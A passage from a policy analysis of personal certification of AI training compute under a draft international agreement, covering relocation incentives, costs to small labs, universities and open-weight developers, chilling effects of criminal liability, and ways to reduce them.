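Certification would probably cost a large developer much less than moving would. The table roughly compares the two costs for a developer with 50,000 H100s, whose chip time is worth about $1.3 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Assumption | Yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| **Certifying** | | |
| Staff and outside checks | About twice the early cost of section 404 at a large company | 12 |
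| Extra pay for two signers | $2 million each | 4 |
| Lost chip time | 0.5% of the fleet | 7 |
| Total | | 23 |
| **Moving abroad** | | |
| Idle chips during the move | Three months, spread over five years | 66 |
| Extra pay for staff who move | $100,000 each for 500 people | 50 |
| Lost customers | 2% of $5 billion in gross profit | 100 |
| Cheaper electricity | 4 cents less per kilowatt-hour | −22 |
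| Total | | 194 |

On these figures, moving costs about eight times as much as certifying. An electricity saving of four cents per kilowatt-hour is worth about as much as certification costs. The table's figures apply only if the developer can take its chips with it, which export controls might prevent.

If every country with many AI chips belonged to the agreement, a company would gain almost nothing by moving training from one to another, because it would still have to certify its runs and obey the same ceiling. Some countries might have shorter sentences for false certification or less active prosecutors, but this would matter little to an executive who intends to tell the truth, and the parent company's certificate would cover the run wherever it took place.

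The calculation changes if a country with plenty of chips and power stays outside the agreement. A developer that moved there would save the $23 million, but the larger attraction would be the freedom to train above the ceiling. In this example, moving would pay if that freedom were worth more than $171 million a year ($194 million minus the $23 million saved). A company that expected a much better model to bring in billions might well move.

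Treaty states could make moving less profitable by closing their markets to developers that leave. If the company lost half of its $5 billion in gross profit instead of 2%, moving would pay only if training above the ceiling were worth about $2.6 billion a year. The threat would be weaker if another government offered to replace the lost income.

Small developers can move training abroad more easily than large ones because many rent their chips. A start-up could keep its staff where they are and rent from a data center in another country within days. If certification cost $50,000 and the training run cost $210,000, moving the run could cut the total bill by almost a fifth, unless the implementing law also covered training that companies pay for abroad.

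The threat of relocation can influence governments even when few companies move. The UK Treasury wants to halve the burden of the country's senior-manager rules, partly because it worries about competitiveness. A treaty state whose developers threatened to leave might weaken its certification requirements, and other states might then feel pressure to follow.

### Who bears the burden

Fixed costs burden small organisations most. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that audit costs were already disproportionately high for small companies before the act and that the gap widened afterwards. The $23 million in the example is less than 2% of the value of the large developer's chip time. The US Commerce Department's estimate for its proposed AI reports works out at about 330 hours per company each year, or about $50,000 at $150 an hour. That is more than twice the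 cost of a training run at the draft agreement's approval threshold.

A start-up near the threshold might avoid any run that would require a certificate. That may be acceptable, since the agreement is meant to limit training, but it would give large developers an advantage over small competitors that couldn't afford to seek approval.

At a university, a laboratory with 16 H100s could reach the approval threshold in about 18 days at 40% utilization, and a doctoral student could start the run without telling anyone. The university's president could sign the certification but would know very little about the run. It would be better for the director of each cluster to certify the figures and for the university to supply a list of its clusters and cloud contracts. Several universities could also share one cluster, whose operator would prepare the records for all of them.

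Developers that release their models' weights can't know who trains those models further, so their officers should certify only the training that the developer did or arranged. If the developer published a compute record with the weights, anyone who built on the model could copy the earlier total into their own declaration. A volunteer project that trains a model on chips in many people's homes may have no company or officers, so whoever controls the training code should sign. That person might be an unpaid student, and a ten-year maximum sentence would give them a strong reason to stop the project.

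### Whether criminal liability deters useful research

Researchers might object that the threat of prison would discourage valuable work, including AI safety research. A scientist who doesn't understand the counting rules may abandon a legal experiment for fear of accidentally breaking them. Gao and Zhang found that patents fell more at companies at high risk of lawsuits, which gives this objection some support.

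The main reply is that the proposed ten-year offence covers only knowing falsehoods, not honest errors. It also would not punish anyone for an experiment that fails or produces a more capable model than expected.

This reply is legally sound, but it may not reassure people. An innocent officer can still spend a year under investigation and pay a lawyer throughout. The lesser offence, for recklessness, is also less clear, because it depends on whether the officer took "reasonable steps". UK bankers face a similar test, and the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* says the regulator can't list every step that would satisfy it. This uncertainty gives honest people a reason to be defensive. A legislature worried about research could begin with the knowing offence and add recklessness only after officers have some experience with the forms.

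The agreement is meant to prevent some research. If a laboratory abandons a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it does so because the run exceeds the agreement's ceiling, not because of the certificate. Only lawful research that people give up because they are afraid to sign counts as a side effect of certification.

### Ways to reduce the side effects

High thresholds would exempt the most people from certification. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because compute tracks cost, so the thresholds direct regulation at the developers with the most money. The draft agreement sets a much lower ceiling, so that approach would exempt too much of the training it covers.

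The law could instead set the threshold by the number of chips a company controls. With 100 H100s at 40% utilization, a developer would need about ten months to reach the ceiling. Companies with fewer chips could file a short annual declaration and would need a personal certificate only if they wanted to train above 10^23 FLOP. They would still need approval for smaller runs above the approval threshold.

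Any exemption gives companies a reason to stay under its threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) found that some US companies had an incentive to stay small to avoid section 404. A developer that stops at 99 chips does little harm to an AI agreement, but one that splits into three companies with 99 chips each would harm it, so the law would have to count related companies' chips together. Temporary exemptions can also become permanent. US regulators postponed the auditor's check for small companies several times, and in 2010 Congress exempted them for good.

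Standard forms would reduce the need for lawyers, particularly if the regulator supplied software that filled in the schedules from a scheduler's logs. The regulator should be able to simplify the forms later without a new treaty. In 2007, the US audit regulator let auditors concentrate on the main risks and adapt their tests to a company's size, and most companies in a later survey said this had cut their costs by at least a quarter.

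Advance rulings would help with disputes about which compute counts. Before a training run, a developer could ask the regulator whether it must count the compute used for synthetic data that it later discarded. The regulator would answer within, say, ten working days, and nobody could prosecute an officer for following the answer if she had described the facts honestly. Publishing the rulings without company names would spare other developers from asking the same question.

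Insurance could pay an officer's lawyer while she is under investigation, but it shouldn't pay her fines, and she should have to repay the insurer if a court convicts her of lying. Premiums may be high at first. In a small sample of companies incorporated in New York, cited by Coates and Srinivasan, the median premium for insuring directors and officers rose by more than 150% between 2001 and 2004. Securities lawsuits also increased after the act but soon returned to their earlier level, so the rise may partly reflect the scandals of the time.

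A correction period would help officers who discover a mistake after signing. Under an early version of California's SB 1047, a developer that wrongly certified a model as safe, but did so in good faith, would have counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) adds that an unreasonable safety finding would not have qualified. Thirty days is too long to leave a cluster undeclared, but it would be reasonable for correcting an arithmetic error in a finished run, where a delay gives the company no extra computing.
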